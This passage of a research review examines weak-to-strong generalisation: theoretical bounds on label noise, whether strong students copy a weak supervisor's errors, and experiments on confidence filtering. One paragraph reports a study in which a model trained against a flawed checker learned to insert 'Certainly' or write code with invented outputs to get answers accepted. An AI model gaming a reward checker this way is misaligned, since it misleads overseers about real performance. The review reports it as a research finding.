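Lang and colleagues' method for estimating expansion uses true labels, so a developer who has only weak labels cannot apply it as it stands. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, asked what a student can achieve without such an assumption. They let the flip rate depend on both the item and its true label, and write ρ for a limit on the sum of an item's two flip rates, which must stay below 1. If the student simply chooses the classifier that fits the noisy labels best, then with high probability

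excess error ≤ 3Cρ + 4G(n)

The excess is measured against the best classifier the student can represent. C is 1 when the error is the share of wrong answers, and G(n) is a sampling error that disappears as the number of labels n grows. The first term does not shrink with more data. Im and Grigas also proved that any method that uses only noisy labels has an expected excess error of at least ρ/16 in some case.

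The proof uses three items. The first is always "correct" and the last is always "incorrect", so only the middle one is in doubt. With ρ = 0.5, its probability of being "correct" is 2/3 in one world and 1/3 in the other. In the first world, a quarter of the true "correct" labels flip, so the probability of a "correct" label falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. In the second, a quarter of the true "incorrect" labels flip, so it rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. The middle item's labels are evenly split in both worlds, so no number of them can show which answer is better.

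A developer therefore needs clean labels or further assumptions to remove this error. Without them, no method improves on plain training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, the two bounds are far apart, allowing an excess error anywhere between about 1% and 60% at ρ = 0.2. The lower bound also doesn't apply to the easier noise that Menon and colleagues studied, in which both labels flip at the same rate. The analysis doesn't cover items that the supervisor always gets wrong, because their flip rate is 1.

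Confidence scores could help with the middle item only if they were accurate for that item, not just on average. Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student is better than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe two scenarios with identical inputs, weak labels and students. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. They also show that a modest number of true labels can provide the missing information. For a linear student choosing among m supervisors, the number required depends on at most m − 1 unknown directions, not on the size of the student's representation.

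### Would an able enough student learn the errors anyway?

So far, the student has avoided the supervisor's errors because it could not represent them or did not separate them from correct labels. *Weak to Strong Generalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (2025), argues that this protection should fail as students improve. A Bayesian student favours whichever hypothesis best predicts its data. If one of its hypotheses is an accurate model of the weak supervisor, that hypothesis predicts both the right labels and the wrong ones, so with enough data the student will favour it.

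The essay compares ordinary weak-to-strong learning to studying from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Being slightly more capable than the supervisor isn't enough for perfect imitation. For example, if a supervisor is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails", its predictions, sampled one at a time, look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that knows both of the supervisor's hypotheses may still have no hypothesis of a fair coin. But the essay expects a student far stronger than its supervisor to learn the errors eventually.

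A student could learn a systematic error from a small surplus of wrong labels. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true rule over the supervisor's technical-word rule, and under either rule expects one label in five to be a slip. For wrong answers that repeat a technical word, each wrong label multiplies the odds for the supervisor's rule by 4, and each right label divides them by 4. A surplus of five wrong labels is then enough to make the supervisor's rule more likely, since 4⁵ = 1,024. The 800 items in the worked example have a surplus of 200. After filtering, the surplus is 270, compared with just over 100 in a size-matched control.

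One reply is that real students have limited data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor and a student that were linear models of the same type, both trained to convergence without regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions). The student did better than its supervisor with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few it missed the signal, and with too many it inherited the supervisor's noise. In some settings this intermediate range split in two or extended up to the number of parameters.

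Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage. If this is common, training on a filtered set could work better than training on the full set simply because the filtered set is smaller. Detecting this would require a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

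The length of training has a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small neural network trained on labels from a linear one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training but could get worse if training continued. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that in the best case the student's error scales with the square of its supervisor's. With other stopping times or more complex targets, the improvement can be smaller or absent.

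Regularisation and prior knowledge can also keep a student from imitating its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can make up for a supervisor's having too little regularisation, and can outperform the supervisor if the student's regularisation suits the target better. In a nonlinear model, they showed that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and supply the hard ones from its broader pretraining. The LessWrong essay accepts that pretraining matters, but notes that imitation becomes easier if the pretraining data already contain many of the weak model's outputs, and that prior knowledge helps less on tasks beyond anything in those data.

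These replies explain why imitation is often incomplete, but they don't cover every kind of error. The results on sample size and training time come from simple models, where the student often does better because it hasn't had enough data or training to fit the noise. But according to the theory of spurious correlations, a misleading cue may be easier to learn than the true rule, so a student could learn it well before training stops.

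The essay proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. If every label doubles the odds of the rule it supports, enough labels will still lead the student to imitate the supervisor. Later labels would therefore have to count for less and less, so that the combined weight of all the labels stays finite. In the calculation above, capping that weight at a factor of 100 would leave the true rule ahead by 10 to 1. The essay leaves open how to measure this influence in a neural network. It also suggests giving more weight to labels on which the supervisor is more confident, but this would give confident systematic errors a larger share of the limited influence.

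## What do experiments with synthetic errors show?

Theory predicts that two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 study by holding the error rate fixed and changing only which labels were wrong. They constructed most of the errors themselves, so they had a good idea in advance of how easily a student could learn them. But a label that an experimenter has reversed has no confidence score, so the results are only indirect evidence about filtering.

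### Errors that the student can reproduce

In the simplest experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called *linear probes*, on the internal features that a language model computes for each item in SciQ, a set of science questions. Each weak supervisor was a probe that used only the first k features. It learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 items. A student probe with more features can reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

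The students barely improved on their supervisors. On test items, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Li and Cai's formula predicts this, since it gives zero gain when the student can represent everything in the supervisor's labels. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the probes lightly regularised.

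Next, the experimenters replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched each probe's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. Finally, the experimenters added random flips to the labels of a probe with 300 features. The student reached roughly the probe's accuracy, as it would if it averaged out the flips and kept the probe's own errors.

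PGR can be misleading with this mixture, because a student can close much of the gap without correcting any of the probe's own errors. Suppose the probe is right on 80% of items and the experimenter then flips 20% of its labels at random. The labels are now right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that averages out the flips and copies the probe perfectly scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is (80 − 68) / (90 − 68) = 0.55, so it has closed more than half of the gap only by removing the flips that the experimenter added.

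### Label sets of equal accuracy

Burns and colleagues then moved from probes to finetuned language models. For each dataset they started from the true labels and reversed as many as a real weak model gets wrong, choosing the items in different ways:

- at random;
- the items with the longest prompts, or the shortest;
- the items on which the strong model trained on true labels was least confident;
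- the items that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

The real weak model's labels served as the baseline. PGR varied widely between the label sets, although all had the same accuracy. Errors that were harder for the student to imitate generally led to a higher PGR, and random flips were easy to recover from.

The length-based errors show why the average error rate is so uninformative. Reversing the labels on the longest 30% of items produces a supervisor that is 70% accurate overall but wrong on every long item and right on all the others. A student that can tell long prompts from short ones will find no correct labels among the long ones. Flipping 30% of labels at random gives the same overall accuracy, but leaves about 30% of the labels wrong in both groups.

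The two confidence-based sets use the strong model's confidence, not the supervisor's, so they don't correspond to the labels that a filter would keep or discard. One set reverses the labels on the items where the strong model is least sure, which puts the errors where the student has little reason to prefer either answer. The other reverses the labels on the items where the strong model is correct and most confident, so the student has to choose between its training labels and the answers it strongly favors from pretraining.

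The type of error also affected how generalisation changed during training. With a real weak model's labels, students often generalised well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. This overfitting came much sooner when the longest prompts had the wrong labels. With random flips, generalisation often improved throughout training. Training length therefore matters most for errors of intermediate difficulty, which a student can learn, but not immediately.

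Burns and colleagues caution that convenient error structures, such as random noise, are very unlike the human errors that they ultimately want to study.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In an extreme version, the experimenters made imitation trivial by adding either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect" to every prompt, depending on the weak label. The student could then reproduce all of the supervisor's errors by repeating the stated opinion. Even errors that had been diffuse became systematic, because the input now contained the wrong answer.

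| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss rewards the student during training for being confident in its own predictions. It still helped on several tasks, but its average gain nearly disappeared, and results varied widely between tasks (the reported spread is ±0.108).

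In this set-up, every label that a confidence filter keeps matches the opinion in its prompt, so none of them would contradict the copying rule. At best, the filter would remove all the incorrect labels. Copying the opinion and answering correctly would then both fit the remaining labels perfectly, and the student would presumably learn whichever is easier.

### The errors of real weak models

In the main part of their study, Burns and colleagues looked for signs that students trained on ordinary weak labels were imitating their supervisor. One sign was overfitting within the first epoch. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended. The student had not seen any item twice, so it was getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels rather than memorising individual examples.

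On the language tasks, stopping training at the student's best point, as judged by true labels, raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the final student. Stopping where agreement with held-out weak labels was highest recovered only about 5 of those points. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, stopping at the best point raised PGR by around 5 points. A developer without true labels cannot find the best point this way, but the comparison shows how much accuracy the students had reached and then lost.

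The other sign was the rate of agreement between student and supervisor, which was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Together, these two figures set a minimum for the copy rate. In the earlier example, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 96% of its right labels and 64% of its wrong ones, so overall agreement is 86.4%. At most 70 points of that can come from right labels, so at least 16.4 must come from the 30 points of wrong ones. The supervisor's accuracy and the overall agreement are therefore enough to show that the student copied at least about 55% of the errors.

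Larger students, however, copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is surprising because they had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained without early stopping. The trend was strongest on items the supervisor got wrong. It is consistent with the overfitting result, which compares one student at different times, while this one compares students of different sizes at the end of training. A large student can lose some of its early advantage and still finish with fewer copied errors than a small one.

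Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may find it hard to fit the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited finetuning data. They cite similar results from knowledge distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs and often fails to match them despite having enough capacity. They also tried adding random noise to the weak labels to discourage imitation. The students imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but their final accuracy did not improve.

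The trend may not continue when the supervisors are people, whose judgement may be easier to imitate than a small model's output. A model pretrained on human writing has seen many human mistakes and may already have features that predict what a person would say, so finetuning would only have to connect those features to the task. If larger models represent people better, a larger student could copy human errors more readily, which would reverse the trend. The prompt experiment supports the concern about easy imitation, but it tests only the extreme case, so it doesn't show how quickly PGR falls as imitation becomes easier.

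### What true labels change

Structured errors are not always worse than random ones. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the structured errors, they trained a network to 90% accuracy on separate images and used its predictions as weak labels. For the random errors, they kept each true label with 90% probability and otherwise drew a label at random. Since the draw could return the true label, about 9% of these labels were wrong.

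Both kinds of weak label clearly helped the student's error fall faster as the number of true labels, n, increased. If the error is proportional to 1/n^γ, a larger γ means faster learning. Without weak labels, γ was about 0.45. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of n, γ was 0.97 with the trained labeller and 0.81 with random noise. At these rates, ten times as many true labels would cut the error by a factor of about 3 without weak labels, 9 with the trained labeller and 6.5 with random noise. These results don't establish that structured errors were better than random ones, because γ measures the rate of improvement rather than final accuracy, and the two kinds of weak label had slightly different error rates.

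In this method, the student uses the weak labels only to learn which features to look for. A second model then learns the task from true labels, using those features along with the original image. If the labeller calls many deer "horse", a few correctly labelled deer can be enough to undo the confusion, as long as the features still distinguish the two animals. In theory, the weak labels needn't even be attempts at the right answer. Robinson and colleagues also obtained faster learning on 100 fine categories from weak labels that gave only one of 20 broad groups. Ordinary weak-to-strong training has no such second stage, so the student has nothing to correct a consistent confusion with.

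A more recent comparison also used true labels, but mixed a small number of them into the weak ones. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, labelled medical images with BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical figures and captions. They then trained small image classifiers either on its labels or on true labels randomly flipped at the same nominal error rate. The table gives the student classifier's AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well it ranks positive images above negative ones. Where there are several classes, the AUC is averaged over them.

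| Task and number of weak labels | Error rate | True labels added | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, 50,000 | 27.2% | 10 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| | | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 5,000 | 20.5% | 10 | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| | | 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 5,000 | 28.3% | 50 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
| | | 1,000 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The tumour task is the cleanest comparison because it has only two classes. A student trained on 1,000 true labels alone reached 0.936. Adding 50,000 labels with random errors raised this to 0.958, while adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels, which had the same error rate, lowered it to about 0.855.

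Larger students did not avoid these errors. Across six architectures with between 8 and 89 million parameters, students trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's tumour labels all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. Burns and colleagues found a different trend. The difference may be because the pretrained students had learned from everyday photographs, which taught them little about tumours that could help correct the labels.

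True labels reduced the damage only when they made up a large enough share of the data. On skin lesions, where 1,000 true labels were a sixth of the data, the disadvantage of BiomedCLIP's errors shrank from 0.19 to 0.075. On tumour tissue, where the same number was 2% of the data, it did not shrink. A single training run on pooled labels, unlike Robinson and colleagues' second stage, lets the weak labels outweigh the true ones.

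The result reverses on the chest X-rays. Each image can have any of 15 labels, and most of the findings are rare. If a finding is present in 2% of images, random flips at 28.3% create about 19 false positives for every true positive. BiomedCLIP only judged each image normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues copied that judgement across the labels. That judgement at least correlates with most of the findings. The error rates also aren't really matched, because 28.3% is the error rate of the single judgement, not of the 15 labels. So this result is better evidence about flipping rare labels than about systematic errors in general.

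### Concentrated errors and unlearned ones

Errors can also be concentrated on particular wrong options without depending on the individual item. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, finetuned a text classifier on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. They replaced 20% of the labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option that clean models most often confuse with the right one. Random replacement lowered accuracy on 1,065 test items by 3.4 points, and replacement with the confusable option lowered it by 7.4.

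In both cases the right label remains far more common than any wrong one, so a student with unlimited data should average out either kind of error. With limited data, it matters how concentrated the errors are. On the twelve-option task, random replacement gives each wrong option less than 2% of the labels for a class, while replacement with the confusable option gives that one option all 20%. A simple word-count classifier did much worse when the share of wrong labels rose to 40%. It lost 19.5 points with random replacement and 35.1 with the confusable option, which then had 40% of the labels against only 60% for the right one.

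The finetuning results come from one run per condition. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but arbitrary wrong option, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of concentrating errors from the effect of choosing a plausible mistake. They used the test items to pick the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

Real labellers' errors are also uneven across classes. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from the language model Llama-3-70b with synthetic noise on a dataset about relationships between words. The two had similar overall error rates, but the language model's accuracy varied more from class to class.

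A student may not learn an error pattern that an experimenter calls systematic. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models, which score the quality of responses, trained on graded human feedback. Shifting the grades systematically made the training labels harder to fit but hardly changed performance on clean validation data, whereas random corruption worsened both training fit and validation performance. Since the models did not reproduce the systematic shifts on new data, the shifts were not systematic errors for those students in the sense used here.

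In reinforcement learning with a checker, the checker marks each answer a model produces, and training reinforces the accepted ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random noise slowed training but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid the format.

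Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and its accuracy plateaued at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model began to write code with invented outputs, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse could happen even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another comparison, a one-sided error pattern caused collapse, while a two-sided version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

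Some of this harm is specific to reinforcement learning, where the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts, making the checker's mistakes more common. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step. A fixed set of weak labels cannot get worse in this way, so a model trained on one is more likely to plateau at the supervisor's level than to collapse.

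*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. It describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. For learning from preferences, the review reports that noise that depended on an item's features badly affected a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method without explicit noise correction often did better.

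### Where a threshold was applied

Burns and colleagues tried a confidence threshold on the labels of real weak models, but not in their synthetic-error experiments. Robinson and colleagues, Khan and Misri, and Egashira and colleagues did not apply one to their faulty labels or rewards either. These experiments show which errors students learn, but not whether a confidence filter would have removed them.

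Before adding noise, Khan and Misri kept an example only if a second pass chose the intended answer without seeing it. As they note, this screening cannot remove a mistake that both passes make. A model from another family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the same confusable option that Khan and Misri had used for their concentrated noise. Either model could have been wrong in these cases, but the disagreements were far from evenly spread across the options.

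Xu and colleagues describe a true confidence filter for the tumour images. It kept a positive label if BiomedCLIP gave a tumour a probability of at least 0.70, and a negative label if that probability was at most 0.03. About 51% of images passed, and label accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, which means the filter kept about 59% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones. The comparison with random flips uses the unfiltered error rate of 27.2%, so it doesn't show whether the errors that pass the filter are more harmful than random flips at the filtered rate of 16.4%.

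Filtering by agreement worked much better in the 2025 study *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, which trained models on their own answers to increasingly long multiplication problems.

The experimenters trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised label accuracy from an average of 31% to 93.3%. After seven rounds without a filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was 13.7%. Combining the agreement rule with one that removed unusually short answers made accuracy on these problems nearly perfect.

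These were the models' natural errors, and they were well suited to filtering. A long multiplication has very many possible wrong answers, so separate slips rarely coincide. A wrong label passes only if at least four models gave the same wrong answer. The experimenters had also already noticed that most wrong answers left out steps and were too short, and the length rule targeted this pattern.

A threshold also changes which items the student trains on, and this can matter even when every label is right. Burns and colleagues tested this by training students on true labels for items up to a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of items fixed. Test accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, although large models trained only on easy items often did well. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles performed well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than before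 finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

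## How has filtering performed on the errors that weak models really make?

In an early trial with real weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the strong student on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The pattern was the same on the language tasks and on chess puzzles.

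Filtering may have failed because it discarded so much data. Poor calibration doesn't explain the failure, because the supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated, so the most confident ones should have been cleaner than the rest. Averaging out random errors at a rate r takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels as learning from clean ones, so a perfectly clean subset is as useful as the full set only if it contains at least (1 − 2r)² of the labels. That share is 4% when the labels are 60% accurate, 16% at 70% and 36% at 80%. Keeping 5% to 20% of the labels could therefore help at 60% accuracy, but barely at 70% and not at all at 80%, even if the filter removed every error.

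This calculation fits the trial well without assuming any confident systematic errors, but it doesn't rule them out. It also depends on the student being short of data, which may not be true of a large pretrained model. The trial itself was preliminary. Burns and colleagues did not fully tune the method, and their short account gives no student accuracies and mentions no size-matched control.

### Agreement across reworded questions

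Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, kept half of the questions and measured confidence by consistency. They put each question to the weak supervisor in several versions. For multiple-choice questions they reordered the options, and for mathematics problems they had GPT-4o reword the text. They then calculated the entropy of the answers:

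S = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of versions to which the supervisor answered y. If all five versions of a question get the same answer, the entropy is 0. If four get one answer and the fifth gets another, it is 0.50. Guo and Yang kept the questions in the lower half of the entropy range, along with all the answers to them, including any minority answers.

On all four datasets, the accuracy of the weak labels fell steadily as entropy rose, so the score identified many of the supervisor's errors. The table shows how filtering affected the students' accuracy when both conditions had the same number of training examples. HellaSwag tests commonsense reasoning, MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, ETHICS tests moral judgements about short stories, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

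| Supervisor → student | HellaSwag, unfiltered → filtered | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 81.2% → 80.0% | 44.4% → 44.6% | 67.2% → 81.3% | 6.2% → 6.5% |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 84.2% → 84.8% | 50.9% → 50.9% | 73.4% → 81.6% | 5.9% → 7.2% |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 78.6% → 84.1% | 44.8% → 47.1% | 60.5% → 80.4% | 7.1% → 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 86.6% → 87.4% | 58.8% → 59.4% | 66.9% → 82.9% | 9.2% → 9.6% |

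Filtering helped in most cases, but only the ETHICS gains are consistently large. Many of the others are too small to interpret. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 6.5%, which is about four more correct answers out of 1,319. This raised the PGR from 0.24 to 0.43 because the student trained on true labels scored only 7.4%.

The ETHICS gains are also unusual. The Llama2-7B supervisor was right 79.0% of the time, so a student that copied all its answers would have scored the same. The three students trained on its unfiltered labels scored between 60.5% and 73.4%. Something other than faithful copying must have harmed them, and filtering largely fixed the problem, but the results don't show what it was.

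This is not a true size-matched control, even though the two sets had equal numbers of examples, because the unfiltered set had one version of every question and the filtered set had several versions of half the questions. Seeing the options in different orders could help a student even without a filter. The closest thing to a control for this is Guo and Yang's second method, which uses the same reworded questions but keeps them all and gives more weight in training to answers the supervisor repeats more often. With the number of examples held equal, filtering beat reweighting by 5 to 10 points on ETHICS and by smaller margins on HellaSwag. On MMLU, reweighting did better for all four pairs, by up to 4 points. MMLU covers so many subjects that discarding half its questions may leave too few on some of them.

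Guo and Yang also trained students on all the reworded versions of the kept questions. On MMLU, this lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.9% with unfiltered labels to 45.8%. The same labels raised Llama2-13B's accuracy from 44.4% to 50.0%, so the cleanliness of the labels alone cannot explain either result.

### Confidence against random selection

The most informative comparison comes from Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026), who selected the same number of labels either at random or by confidence. The random selection, their "naive" baseline, is therefore close to a size-matched control. Their main confidence score is *internal confidence*, the length-normalised log-probability of the supervisor's answer. In chess and mathematics they also tested *stated confidence*, the supervisor's rating of its own answer.

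Each chess student trained on 50,000 puzzles that a small model had labelled with its chosen move. The small model had trained briefly on 10,000 solved puzzles.

| Chess student | Random selection | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervisor OLMo2-1B, 28.5% accurate* | | | | |
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.1% | 35.2% | 37.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 37.7% | 52.9% |
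| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 38.7% | 54.5% |
| *Supervisor Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% accurate* | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 33.4% | 39.9% |

Filtering by internal confidence beat random selection for seven of the eight students. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 36.9% accuracy, slightly above the same model trained on true labels. The other six gains were between 0.9 and 2.9 points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 37.5%.

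Differences of that size are hard to tell from noise. In a separate test with true labels, increasing the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 38.7% to 36.3%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report each chess model's best result across several sampling settings, and they don't test the differences between confidence and random selection for statistical significance. The ten-point gain for Qwen3-4B stands out, but it is one result among eight.

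Stated confidence was less useful than internal confidence. It made little difference to the OLMo2 students and did worse than random selection for four of the five Qwen3 students. For Qwen3-4B, it gave a gain of 4.8 points, about half the gain from internal confidence. The supervisor and the number of labels were the same in each case, so how well a filter works depends partly on which confidence score it uses.

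The Qwen3 results also show that a very high error rate can do little harm. About 93% of the randomly selected labels were wrong, yet the 14B student trained on them reached 38.1%, only 1.8 points below the result with true labels. A chess position allows many wrong moves, so scattered mistakes rarely reinforce each other. The student must have solved at least a third of the puzzles its supervisor got wrong, so it cannot have copied all the errors. But part of the benefit came from learning the answer format, which even a wrong label can teach. Without training, every student scored zero, and the untrained models often failed to write a valid move.

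### World knowledge and mathematics

On the world-knowledge questions, internal confidence made almost no difference. The table gives average accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks, including SciQ.

| World-knowledge student | Untrained | Random selection | Internal confidence | Internal confidence, with worked examples | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervisor OLMo2-1B, 43.1% accurate* | | | | | |
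| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| *Supervisor Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% accurate* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
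| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 87.0% |

Filtering never changed the score by more than 0.4 points in either direction compared with random selection. OLMo2-13B scored 6.5 points higher with true labels, so there was room for improvement. The keep rate was also favourable, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels for each benchmark as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. A perfect ranking would therefore have kept only correct labels.

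Every student scored higher, by 0.1 to 2.8 points, when internal confidence was calculated with five worked examples before each question than when it was calculated without them. This suggests that confidence calculated without the examples ranked the labels poorly. But the examples may also have changed some of the supervisor's answers, in which case part of the gain came from better labels rather than a better ranking.

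The averages don't show that training on weak labels sometimes made the student worse. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OLMo2-13B scored 65.4% without training, 54.2% after training on randomly selected weak labels, and 80.0% after training on true labels. Filtering by internal confidence recovered only 1.2 of the 11.2 points lost, but the version with worked examples recovered all of them and reached 67.2%. The supervisor was right on only 33.4% of these questions. The student may have learned a systematic error to which the plain score gave high confidence, though training on mostly wrong labels might also degrade a student in less specific ways.

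In mathematics, the students trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching the supervisor's selected answer. The Qwen3 students trained on a few hundred olympiad problems and were tested on AIME, an American school competition. The LLaMA student trained on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and was tested on other problems from that set.

| Supervisor → student | Untrained | Random selection | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | True labels |
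|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 25.9% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| Gemma3-1B → LLaMA3.1-8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

Internal confidence helped in two cases and hurt in three, but the random baseline here is unusually strong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped the olympiad problems by difficulty and chose how many to draw from each group based on how often the model was right in that group. This required true labels, which a developer would not have. A plain random sample would probably have contained more wrong labels, and confidence filtering might have looked better in comparison.

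Earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards carry no useful information, so gains in the first four rows may be weak evidence about the labels. LLaMA models, such as the student in the last row, appear much less prone to this. That student did worse after training on any of the three selections from Gemma3-1B's labels than with no training, and selection by internal confidence gave the worst result. It scored 1.7 points below random selection, or about eight of the 500 test problems, so the order of the methods is less certain than the absence of any benefit.

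### Cleaner labels or easier examples?

A supervisor tends to be confident on easy items, so confidence filtering changes which questions are in the training set as well as the share of correct labels. Either change can affect the student.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the two in chess, where each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on human attempts. Their neural trust function, a classifier trained on true labels to judge the supervisor's answers, tended to select easier puzzles. They compared ordinary random selection with a random selection that had the same mix of ratings as the trust function's puzzles.

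| Student | Random selection | Random selection of easier puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | −2.2 |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones. Internal confidence also helped Qwen3-4B and slightly hurt Qwen3-14B, so a shift towards easier puzzles may explain part of that pattern, but probably not all of it. The trust function selected easier puzzles than the confidence filter did, yet a random selection matched to the trust function's difficulty gave Qwen3-4B only 2.7 points, compared with 9.9 from internal confidence. No control matches the difficulty of the confidence filter's selection. The existing control may not isolate difficulty perfectly either, because a supervisor could be right more often on easier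 puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the label accuracy of the two random selections as comparable, but they don't report the figures.

The OLMo2 results suggest that accurate labels are not enough if the supervisor can solve only the easier puzzles. Of the OLMo2-1B labels that the trust function selected, 93% were correct. OLMo2-13B scored 41.5% after training on them, compared with 54.5% after training on true labels for an ordinary mix of puzzles. The 7% of labels that were wrong could explain some of this gap, but the lack of hard puzzles is a likely cause too.

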